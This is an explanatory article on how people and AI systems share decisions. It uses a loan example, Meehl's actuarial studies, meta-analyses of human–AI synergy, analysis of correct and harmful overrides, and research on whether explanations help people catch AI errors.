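# Human–AI Collaboration in Algorithmic Decision-Making: Explanation, Oversight and Delegation

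## What are the ways for people and algorithms to share a decision?

Algorithmic decision-making means using a computer's output to answer, or help answer, a question about a particular case, such as whether a bank should lend to an applicant or whether a parole board should release a prisoner. The algorithm may be a formula with two inputs, a machine-learning model fitted to millions of past cases, or a language model that writes its recommendation in sentences. People usually play some part in the decision. Researchers in human–AI collaboration study how to divide the work between the system and the people around it, and how good the resulting decisions are.

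Most of the arrangements researchers have studied fit one of three workflows, which Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, describe as assistance, combination and delegation. In assistance, the AI advises and a person decides. In combination, a rule merges the person's judgment with the model's. In delegation, each case goes to either the person or the model alone.

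### One loan application, three workflows

Suppose a man asks a bank for a loan of €15,000. A model trained on the bank's past loans uses his income, debts and payment record to estimate his chance of default at 18%. The bank's policy is to refuse anyone above 15%. But the loan officer has talked to him and knows that his income fell last year because he took parental leave, and that he went back to full pay last month. None of this is in his file, so it is private information, meaning facts about a case that the human has and the algorithm does not.

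Under assistance, the officer sees the 18% estimate and makes the decision herself. The model is a decision aid, which gives a recommendation, score or prediction to a person who makes the final decision. If she grants the loan anyway, that is an override, a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. An explanation, which is information shown with the output about why the system produced it, can affect whether she overrides the score. If the screen lists the fall in income as the factor that raised the estimate most, she can see that the estimate rests on something she knows is temporary. If it lists three missed card payments, the parental leave is largely irrelevant and she has less reason to depart from the score. Human oversight, which means monitoring an AI system and intervening where needed to reduce the risk of harm, is part of the workflow because the lender doesn't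 pay out the loan until she approves it.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and rejecting its output when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong, but people also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. To measure either mistake, an experimenter has to know which outputs were wrong. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 works from 2023 to 2025, describes a loan experiment whose designers fixed the AI's accuracy in advance so that participants received both sound and misleading advice.

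Under combination, the officer makes her own recommendation and a formula combines it with the model's prediction. One method, which Kerrigan and colleagues proposed and Nalisnick and colleagues analyse, needs only the model's probability and a record of the officer's past correct and incorrect recommendations. Suppose she recommended approval for 80% of past applicants who repaid and 40% of those who defaulted, and she now recommends approval. The rule multiplies the model's 18% chance of default by 0.4, which gives 0.072, and the 82% chance of repayment by 0.8, which gives 0.656. Dividing 0.072 by the sum of the two, 0.728, gives a new default probability of about 10%, and the bank lends.

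The calculation assumes that, among applicants with the same eventual outcome, the officer's errors are unrelated to the model's. If both tend to misjudge the self-employed, the rule counts the same mistake twice. The calculation also needs a full record of outcomes, but a bank only learns whether the people it lends to repay. Explaining the score does little to help the officer, because she has already given her view and the formula produces the decision. An explanation is more useful to the applicant or to an auditor of the rule. Oversight also shifts from individual files to the rule. Astronomers have used combination to identify supernovae, merging volunteers' classifications of images with a neural network's.

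Delegation means giving a case or task to another party, human or AI, to decide or carry out. The bank might let the model settle every application with an estimate under 5% or over 40%, and leave the rest to officers. The applicant at 18% falls in between, so the system passes his file to the officer, a handover that researchers call deferral. People delegate too. An officer short of time might leave all loans under €2,000 to the model. Online platforms commonly moderate content by delegation, with a model usually catching the obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones, where they can draw on cultural context. An explanation may help the officer see why a deferred file has reached her. But no officer reads an explanation before the model refuses an applicant at 45%, so oversight of those cases has to rely on checking samples or totals.

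Fixed cut-offs are crude, and a better rule would compare how likely the person and the model each are to be right about the case in hand. For the person, that takes metaknowledge, which is knowing which cases one is likely to get right. The counterpart for a model is calibration, which means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the 18% is calibrated, about 18 in every 100 applicants with that estimate default. Calibration can be a low bar because it holds relative to some grouping of cases, as the formal definition that Nalisnick and colleagues use makes explicit. A model that gave every applicant the bank's overall default rate would be calibrated for the applicants as a whole but useless for choosing between them.

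Suppose officers alone make the right call on 70% of files, the model alone on 75%, and officers with the model on 73%. The bank has achieved augmentation, which means that the human with AI performs better than the human alone. Synergy, which some papers call complementarity, requires outperforming both the human alone and the AI alone, so officers with the model would need to exceed 75%. Private information is one reason to hope for synergy, but its existence alone does not satisfy the formal conditions.

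### Readable models and watched decisions

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. One way to achieve it is with a model simple enough to read. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a parole score that the sociologist Ernest Burgess built for Illinois in the 1920s. Burgess took 21 facts about a prisoner, such as his age and whether he had ever held a job, marked each 0 or 1, and added up the marks. Anyone can recompute such a score by hand and see what would have changed it.

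A neural network with millions of parameters can't be read this way, so engineers add a separate procedure to explain it by estimating which features influenced the output, finding similar past cases, or generating a written rationale. This explanation may misdescribe the model even when the model is right about the applicant. The Burgess score avoids this problem because its arithmetic is the whole model. Both directly readable models and added explanations are usually called explainable AI. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, quotes the US defence research agency DARPA, which defines the goal as more explainable models that keep their high performance and users who can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" them.

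In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that if an operator must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to work at a pace and use methods and criteria that the operator can follow, even where a less transparent method would be technically more efficient.

The European Union's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system's operations, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A bank could meet that definition in different ways. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* distinguishes "human-in-the-loop", where a person approves each decision before anyone acts on it, from "human-on-the-loop", where people monitor the system's behaviour and outputs in real time. The Spanish government's open-data portal, datos.gob.es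 (2026), adds "human-in-command", which usually means control over whether and when to use the system. It also warns against treating the labels as equivalent.

The difference affects which errors a person can catch. An officer who signs every file may notice that an applicant has just returned from parental leave. A supervisor who watches a dashboard will not, but she may notice that refusals in one district have doubled since Tuesday, which an officer reviewing files one at a time could easily miss.

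### Meehl and the broken leg

Researchers were comparing experts with formulas before machine learning became a field. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' informal judgment with actuarial rules, which predict from the frequencies of past outcomes. He found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the criteria were, and in all but one the actuarial predictions were about as good as the clinicians' or better. The formulas were tiny by present standards. Nearly all the studies concerned success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and Meehl thought it was too early to generalise broadly.

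Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's accounts of several of the studies, a few of which anticipate modern workflows. In one, Melton had fourteen counselors forecast the first-year grades of 543 university students after an interview of at least 45 minutes. A formula using only an aptitude score and high-school rank made significantly smaller errors. When counselors saw the formula's prediction first, they still tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was of borderline significance. Weak forecasters who used the formula's predictions did as well as the good forecasters. In current terms this is assistance, with augmentation for the weaker counselors and no sign of synergy.

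People can also supply observations for a formula to combine. In another study, skilled readers of interview records rated specific features of each case, and a crude index built from their ratings predicted whether clients would make progress, with a correlation of 0.52 in a new sample of 47. The same readers' overall predictions from the same interviews had no validity, so their difficulty was in combining what they had observed.

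Burgess's parole study shows how much a comparison of human and statistical prediction depends on the scoring. Two prison psychiatrists judged the same population of 1,000 men. Of the men they expected to succeed on parole, 85% and 80% succeeded; of those they expected to fail, 30% and 51% failed. For the Burgess score, Recht gives 86% for success and 51% for failure, while Meehl's summary gives 76% and 69%. On Meehl's figures, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. Both sets of figures give the psychiatrists some advantage, because they could leave out men they marked as doubtful, while the score had to rate everyone.

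Later reviews support Meehl's conclusion. According to Recht, Grove and colleagues (2000) compared 136 pairs of predictions and found mechanical rules ahead by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two close in 48%, and clinicians clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) looked at 48 predictions and found that statistical methods did better in 52%, the two were comparable in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

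Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition, given how Meehl set up the contest. There are few possible outcomes, both sides use the same machine-readable data, and only average performance counts. Take all loan applicants with identical data and let *q* be the share who default. A forecaster gives each of them the same probability of default, *p*, and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between *p* and the outcome, counting default as 1 and repayment as 0. The average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If 12 in 100 default, the average penalty is 0.1056 for a forecast of 12% and 0.112 for a forecast of 20%. Other scoring rules may have a different best forecast, but it still depends only on *q* and the rule. A clinician with the same data therefore cannot beat a table with the correct rates. A table's rates can be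 wrong, however, because populations change, and Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly without constant upkeep.

Meehl himself gave the best-known exception. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. A clinician who knows about the leg will correctly lower the forecast to near zero, even though the table doesn't record injuries. The applicant's parental leave is the same kind of information, relevant to the forecast but missing from the data.

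Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice facts the table leaves out, but asked how often they are right when they claim to have noticed one. If a clinician's record on the cases he calls special is still worse than the table's, Meehl advised ignoring him. The early studies give this advice some support. In Sarbin's comparison of forecasts for 162 Minnesota freshmen, the counselors had an interview, personality and interest inventories and an eight-page form as well as the two numbers in the formula, but they did no better than the formula. Extra information makes it possible to beat the table, but people have to use it well, and they often see exceptions where there are none. Recht has a different reservation, which is that a judge or family doctor may be weighing benefits that the score leaves out, and that the average matters less to the person concerned than their own case.

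### What the human was for

Meehl wanted to keep clinicians for open-ended questions and for observing and recording what a formula could then use. Engineers in aviation were working on a related problem, called function allocation, of deciding which tasks in a system should go to people and which to machines. In 1951 a group under the psychologist Paul Fitts, thinking about future air traffic control, drew up a list that de Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. In the list, humans surpassed the machines of the day at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after long storage, inductive reasoning and judgment. Machines were better at fast and forceful responses, routine repetition, brief storage, deduction and doing many things at once. If people do whatever machines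 do worse, their share of the work changes with each new machine, and Fitts's group said they could not foresee what engineers would build. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a fair approximation of how automation proceeds. Critics object that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) put it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Bainbridge had already described how control room designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the system and take over in an emergency, with skills that faded from lack of use. She also asked by what standard the operator could judge the computer's decisions if the computer had been given the job because human judgment was inadequate.

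Computer scientists were more hopeful. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider imagined people setting goals, forming hypotheses and evaluating results while the computer, as a kind of colleague, did the routine work. Two years later Douglas Engelbart described computers as instruments for enlarging a person's abilities. Tong traces the current debate over whether AI is a teammate or a tool to these two men. Machine-learning decision aids drew on both traditions. They gave clinicians advice from a successor to Meehl's formula, and their designers assumed that the clinician would add context, such as long acquaintance with a patient, and make the final decision. Samu and colleagues conclude that the systems in the work they reviewed remain largely passive, closer to tools than to teammates.

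Language models can now use some information that was once private to the human decision-maker. Meehl remarked in 1986 that computers could barely recognise printed characters, and Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records. In the loan case, a model can use an employer's letter confirming the applicant's return to work once someone adds it to the file, but it can't use what the applicant told the officer in person. An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out several steps towards a goal without instruction at each step, could also request the payslips, check the credit register, estimate the risk and draft the decision. The officer would then set the task and review the result. She would still have formal authority, the right to decide, but she would have little real authority, or effective control over the outcome, if she signed forty files an hour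 based on the agent's summaries.

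## Do people and AI together decide better than either alone?

In experiments, people working with an AI perform better on average than people working alone, but worse on average than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, is better alone. In the terms of the bank example, the experiments show on average augmentation without synergy. These results come from two meta-analyses, which pool many experiments. One mostly covers older predictive models, and the other covers generative AI.

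Some experiments count correct diagnoses, while others time the work or rate the quality of a text. To compare them, analysts convert each result to a unit-free number called Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, a measure of how much individual scores vary. Suppose loan officers working alone get 70 of 100 files right on average, officers with a decision aid get 75, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. The difference is half a standard deviation. Small samples exaggerate this ratio a little, so Hedges' method multiplies it by about 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of participants. With 40 officers, the factor is 0.98 and *g* is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

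Synergy is measured against the human alone or the AI alone, whichever scored higher in that experiment, so a negative *g* means that one of them did better alone than the two did together.

### Two meta-analyses

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans working with AI did better than humans alone (augmentation, *g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (synergy, *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The losses in synergy came from tasks where participants chose among a fixed set of options, which supplied about 85% of the effect sizes and averaged −0.27. Tasks where participants created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, averaged 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes the interval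 included zero.

The result also depended on who was better alone. The combination beat both when the human was better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One group of experimenters in the meta-analysis used the same interface, the same source of participants and equally accurate AI systems for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI. The pooled data can't test this hypothesis directly.

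In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their 2024 analysis in the journal *AutoAnalysis*, this time covering only generative AI. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone, and for those synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). This is lower than the 2024 figure, but the two intervals overlap and the experiments differ in many ways, so the drop is not good evidence that better AI has made synergy harder to reach. All the papers had passed peer review, which takes months, so many of the models they tested are probably no longer current.

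The standard for synergy is demanding because each experiment compares the human–AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone. A bank choosing between its officers and a model would first have to find out which is better. Picking the higher of two measured averages also slightly inflates the baseline, because the higher average is more likely to have benefited from chance. Neither point is likely to explain a loss of a third of a standard deviation, but a small negative *g* in a single experiment is little reason for concern.

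Relative skill also mattered in the update, this time for augmentation. People gained a lot from the AI when it performed better alone than they did, but not when they performed better. The AI was ahead mostly in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally in creation tasks. Together with the 2024 result, this means that a stronger AI tends to raise the person's score but also raises the score the pair must beat to achieve synergy. On the hotel reviews, for example, people working with the AI scored 14 points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone.

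Both augmentation and synergy were greater when the human and the AI divided the labour, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. However, only three experiments in the 2024 data had assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 was not statistically significant. In most decision experiments, the AI and the person each decide the whole case, so one largely repeats the other's work. Dividing the task plausibly avoids this, but Vaccaro and colleagues call their analysis of such factors exploratory. They tested each factor separately, although the factors overlap across experiments, and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the labour may also differ in their tasks or their participants' skill.

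About 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise, so the average synergy of −0.35 is a poor forecast for any particular hospital or bank. Excluding eight outliers from the 54 experiments moves the average to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. For augmentation, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished.

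AI agents also did most of the work on the update. They screened 15,495 records, read the full texts of those that passed and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check random samples. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' screening decisions and 83% of their full-text decisions, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes extracted from the 30 papers it checked. But two models can make the same mistake, and the researchers want larger independent audits.

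### Correct and harmful overrides

Finding where the losses arise requires following individual cases. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) does this for decisions with two possible answers. The person judges the case alone, sees the AI's answer, then makes a final decision. The person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table lists them with counts from two of the seven clinical studies to which the paper applies the scheme.

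| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Final decision | What happened | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | shared error stands | 82 | 1,126 |
| wrong | wrong | right | person drops a shared error | 1 | 245 |
| wrong | right | wrong | harmful override | 238 | 251 |
| wrong | right | right | person accepts a correction | 46 | 827 |
| right | wrong | wrong | AI misleads the person | 21 | 540 |
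| right | wrong | right | correct override | 202 | 954 |
| right | right | wrong | person drops a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| right | right | right | shared right answer stands | 947 | 6,464 |

Three conditions matter for synergy. Agreement means that whenever the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer is the final decision. Human Correction means that when the person overrides the AI, the AI is wrong more often than right. Algorithmic Correction means that when the person gives up her own answer for the AI's, her answer was wrong more often than right. According to Theorem 1 in the paper, if Agreement holds, there is synergy exactly when both correction conditions hold.

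Under Agreement, the final decisions differ from the AI's answers only where the person overrode it. Each correct override adds a right answer that the AI alone would have missed, and each harmful override takes one away. The final decisions are therefore more accurate than the AI's if correct overrides outnumber harmful ones, which is Human Correction. The final decisions differ from the person's first answers only where she switched to the AI's, so they are more accurate than her first answers if the corrections she accepted outnumber the times the AI misled her. Synergy requires beating both. If the AI is more accurate than the person at the start, Human Correction is enough, because decisions that beat the AI's also beat the person's.

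This arithmetic makes Meehl's old question about clinicians precise. To do better than the table, a clinician has to be right in more than half of the cases where he departs from it. The arithmetic doesn't show how to get people to override well.

In the knee MRI study, twelve radiologists classified lesions correctly 76% of the time alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. The radiologists would have had 46 more right answers out of 1,548 if they had always followed the AI. They did worse than the AI because of their overrides, of which 202 were correct and 238 harmful, so Human Correction failed. Algorithmic Correction held, since they accepted 46 correct changes from the AI and were misled by it in 21 cases.

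In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 video clips. Correct overrides outnumbered harmful ones by 954 to 251, and accepted corrections outnumbered accepted misleading advice by 827 to 540. The endoscopists were 77% accurate alone and 80% accurate with the AI, which was 73% accurate alone, so the combination showed synergy. The agreement condition did not hold, because the final decision was right in 245 cases where both earlier answers were wrong, and wrong in 173 cases where both were right. Campagner and colleagues prove that synergy still follows when, as here, the first number is larger than the second. Some of the 245 correct decisions may be due more to a second look at the video than to the AI.

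Appropriate reliance, as these researchers formalise it, does not guarantee synergy. Their definition requires a person to accept right advice more often than not, and to reject wrong advice more often than not. Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree on 130 files, and the model is right on 100 of them. She follows it on 60 of those 100 and correctly rejects its advice on 20 of the other 30. She meets both requirements but gets 80 of the disputed files right, where the model alone would have got 100. When most of the advice is good, even a small tendency to reject good advice causes many wrong decisions.

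Four of the seven studies showed no synergy, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it, but their counts suggest that clinicians overrode the AI too often. Across the four studies, clinicians and the AI disagreed 3,204 times, and the clinicians kept their own answer in 74% of those cases. More than half of these overrides (1,339) were harmful, while clinicians gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 169 times. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch, so a clinician who overrides it as often as before will do more harm than good.

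Five of the studies used a simulated AI: the knee MRI study, a study of heart traces, and three endoscopy sub-studies on bleeding, small-bowel inflammation and ulcerative colitis. Of these, only the ulcerative colitis sub-study found synergy. The colorectal study and a study of spinal X-rays used real systems, and both found synergy. Researchers can choose how accurate a simulated AI is, and its errors may not resemble those a real system makes on hard images. But in all three studies with synergy, the clinicians alone were also at least slightly better than the AI, so seven studies aren't enough to tell whether the use of a real system or the clinicians' advantage explains the synergy. The X-ray result, a rise from 79% to 88%, is the most striking but also the least secure, because it rests on seven orthopaedists and twelve images.

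### Why confidence is a poor guide

A bank might try to avoid harmful overrides by asking the officer and the model for probabilities and letting a fixed rule decide, perhaps by averaging the two or following whichever is more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, in some populations of cases, both of these rules are less accurate than either forecaster alone, even when the forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more forecasters into a yes or a no. To be at least as accurate as the least accurate forecaster in every population, a rule must always follow the same forecaster, apart from exact ties at 50% and cases in which another forecaster is completely certain.

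Combining two calibrated forecasts can lead to worse decisions than following either one alone. Suppose the officer and the model each put every applicant's chance of repaying at either 80% or 30%, and there are 200 applicants. Both give 80% to the same 90 people, of whom 80 would repay. Both give 30% to another 90, of whom 30 would repay. They disagree about the last 20, ten in each direction, and none of these would repay. Each forecaster is calibrated, because each gives 80% to 100 people, of whom 80 would repay, and 30% to 100, of whom 30 would. If the bank followed either one alone, lending at 80% and refusing at 30%, it would get 150 decisions right. If it went by the average, which is 55% for the disputed applicants, it would wrongly lend to all 20 and get only 140 right. Following the more confident forecaster gives the same result, since 80% is further from 50% than 30% is.

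Calibration describes each forecaster separately. Among the applicants to whom the officer gives an 80% chance of repaying, 80% repay, but none of those to whom the model gives 30% do. She can't see this in her own record, but a bank that recorded both forecasts alongside the outcomes would notice it and refuse the disputed applicants. It would then get 160 decisions right, achieving synergy with the same two forecasters.

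Peng and colleagues identify two routes in methods that combine predictions successfully: learning from joint records and relying on independent errors. If jurors are each right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote of many jurors is more accurate than any one of them. The rule that merged the loan officer's recommendation with the model's 18% relied on a similar assumption, which nobody can guarantee when the person and the model work from much the same file.

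The theorem concerns the worst case. Any such rule does worse than both forecasters in some population, but that may not be the population a bank serves. The theorem also doesn't cover a person who studies the case itself, because the rules use only probabilities. Its exception for certainty allows an arrangement in which one party decides and the other steps in only to stop obvious mistakes. Meehl's professor with the broken leg fits this exception, but an officer who is 95% sure does not, because she may be right far less than 95% of the time in the cases where the model disagrees with her.

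### Private information

Overrides can help only if the person has relevant information that the AI's output doesn't already reflect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalizes this. If *v*(*H*) is the value of the best decisions someone could make with the human's information, and *v*(*H*, *A*) is the value with the AI's information as well, then the marginal value of the AI is *v*(*H*, *A*) − *v*(*H*). This is close to zero for an expert who already has all the information the model provides, however accurate the model is. A new version of the model may score higher on its own but add almost nothing to her decisions, if the improvement is in things she could already do.

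Likewise, the person adds *v*(*H*, *A*) − *v*(*A*) to the AI. In the loan case, the officer adds knowledge of the applicant's parental leave. Two pieces of information can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If the officer's knowledge and a fact known only from the model's data would each lower the estimate from 18% to 16%, neither alone gets the applicant under the bank's 15% limit. Together they might lower it to 14%, and the bank would lend.

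These are the values an ideal decision-maker could extract, and real people often extract much less. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies a measure of this kind to an experiment on detecting faked videos. The AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible improvement over having no information, while people's unaided decisions provided about 15%. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions reached only about 30%, even though they and the AI drew on different information. The AI relied more on flickering faces, while people relied more on whether someone in the video had dark skin.

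### Could the participants have known better?

Such losses may not be due to human bias. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that many experiments don't give participants enough information to find the right answer. Before calling a decision flawed, they say, a researcher has to show that a perfectly rational person with the same information could have made a better one. That person would need to know the possible outcomes, the available choices and how the researchers will score them, and be able to work out how likely each outcome is given the AI's prediction. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

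Their main illustration is an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants see each flight's details, a model's prediction of whether it will be late, and the model's "confidence". They are told that the model is right 80% of the time, but not how often flights are late. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or pass up a punctual one. Suppose the model correctly identifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of "late" means an 80% chance of delay, so participants should not book. If only one flight in ten is late, the same prediction means a 31% chance, so they should book. The confidence score doesn't resolve this, because participants can't tell whether it already accounts for how often flights are late. If people in one condition followed wrong predictions more often, researchers would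 therefore have no grounds for calling it over-reliance.

When a task is properly specified, researchers can try to identify where participants go wrong. A participant may start from a wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, revise her estimate by too much or too little, or estimate correctly and still pick the worse option. Each error needs a different remedy. When the task is underspecified, it is hard to tell these errors from cases where the participant was solving a different problem than the researchers intended.

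The objection bears more on why the losses occurred than on whether they did. If people with an AI scored 69% and the AI alone scored 73%, they did four percentage points worse than the AI, whatever they had been told. The 238 harmful overrides in the MRI study may still have been reasonable, depending on what the radiologists knew about the AI's record and their own. An experiment that withholds this information may understate how well people could do with the same system if they had it. But people in many real jobs lack it too. A loan officer, for example, may never have seen the model's error rate for people like the applicant in front of her. Research on explanation and feedback covers the effect of providing such information.

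### When the AI is far ahead

Most experiments so far have involved an AI and people of roughly similar ability, but in some newer comparisons the AI did much better. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system presented in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system runs a panel of AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, order tests and debate the results before settling on an answer. According to Park Jeong-min (2026), reporting for the South Korean site iNews24, it was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. Park also reports that on cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

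These figures compare the system with physicians working separately, so they don't measure synergy, but they allow a rough estimate of how much a physician could add. If the physician's errors on the hard cases are unrelated to the system's, then in 100 cases there would be about 6 that only the physician gets right (0.36 × 17) and about 53 that only the system gets right (0.83 × 64). If she always knew which of the two to believe, accuracy would rise from 83% to 89%. But if she insists on her own answer in 4 of those 6 cases, she cancels the whole benefit by also insisting on it in 4 of the 53. Just to match the accuracy of the system alone, she has to be nearly nine times as likely to insist when she is right as when she is wrong. The radiologists in the MRI study had much easier conditions, since their AI was only four points better than they were, but they still did less well with it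 than it did alone.

The assumption of unrelated errors probably favors the physician, since a case the system gets wrong is likely to be difficult for her too. But the choice of physicians puts her at a disadvantage. As Park notes, TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams usually handle such cases in hospitals, and the study tested generalists. On the same assumption, a specialist who was right on 60% of the cases would have about 10 chances to correct the system and 33 to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Her task would still be hard, but much less hopeless, and she could improve the odds by overriding the system only when a finding plainly rules out its diagnosis.

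The study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what happens to patients. The system received the findings it requested, but on a ward someone has to examine the patient, notice that she is confused or short of breath, and decide what to record. Meehl's skilled readers contributed more by rating features for a formula to combine than by making the forecast themselves, and a physician working with a system that is much better at diagnosis may be in a similar position. Microsoft has begun a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in its emergency department and hospital wards. The study could measure synergy if the researchers record the system's diagnosis, the physician's diagnosis before she sees it, and the final decision.

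## Do explanations help people see when the AI is wrong?

On average, explanations add little to the accuracy of people who already see the AI's advice. They help more when they make checking an answer much easier than working it out, but few of the explanations researchers have tested do this. Much of the evidence comes from older predictive models and from people recruited online.

### What the loan officer might see

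The loan officer knows about the applicant's parental leave, which isn't in the model's data. The information the bank displays beside the 18% estimate affects how much she can use that fact.

Feature attribution divides the estimate among the facts in the file. A common method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and treat the facts as players sharing a payout. Suppose only income and debts matter. The model's estimate is 10% with neither fact, 16% with income alone, 11% with debts alone and 18% with both. Adding income first raises the estimate by 6 points, and adding it second raises it by 7, so its share is the average, 6.5. Debts add 1 or 2 points, so their share is 1.5. Together the shares make up the 8-point rise from 10% to 18%. With more facts, the method averages over every possible order. Another method, LIME, makes small changes to the file, records how the output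 changes and fits a simple formula to the results. With either method, the officer can see that income raised the estimate most, but not whether it deserved so much weight.

An example-based explanation shows her similar past cases, perhaps three applicants with about the same income, debts and payment record, two of whom defaulted. If their files don't record why their incomes fell, she can't tell whether they had lost their jobs or were on leave like this applicant.

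A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the file that would have changed the result. For example, with €300 more a month, the applicant would have scored 14%, under the bank's 15% limit. This is close to what the officer needs, since she knows his pay has gone back up by more than that. But it only shows how the model would score him, and a higher income in the file lowers the score whether or not it lowers the risk. A related method, called an anchor, finds facts that settle the result almost regardless of the rest of the file, such as a sharp fall in income together with high debts.

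The bank could also use a readable model like the Burgess parole score. If it added two points for a fall in income, the officer could subtract them herself and see whether the applicant would pass.

Displayed confidence isn't strictly an explanation, because it gives no reasons. If the screen shows that the estimate could plausibly lie anywhere between 11% and 27%, the officer has grounds to check it more carefully but doesn't know what to check. Researchers often use confidence as the baseline to compare explanations with. In the loan experiment in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), for instance, everyone who received AI advice saw the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy. Some groups also saw three similar applicants, Shapley values, an anchor rule or three counterfactuals, so the researchers could separate the effect of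 the explanation from the effect of the advice.

### Trusting more without judging better

Explanations are meant to help an officer decide when to follow a model. If the explanation makes sense, she should accept the model's output, and if it doesn't, she should look again. A good explanation would therefore widen the gap between how often she accepts correct outputs and how often she accepts wrong ones. It is much easier to make her accept more outputs of both kinds, and the two effects can look alike.

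Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 files. Without an explanation, the officer follows it on 70% of the files where it is right and 50% of those where it is wrong, so she gets 56 plus 10 right, or 66. With an explanation, she follows it on 90% and 70%, and gets 72 plus 6 right, or 78. Her score rises by 12, although the gap between the two rates is still 20 points and she would have scored 80 by following the model every time. When there are two possible answers and the model's accuracy is *p*, accepting an extra share *d* of both right and wrong outputs changes her accuracy by *d*(2*p* − 1), which is a gain whenever the model is right more than half the time.

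Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier successes were open to this objection. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained its answers, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that people would gain little by trusting the AI blindly.

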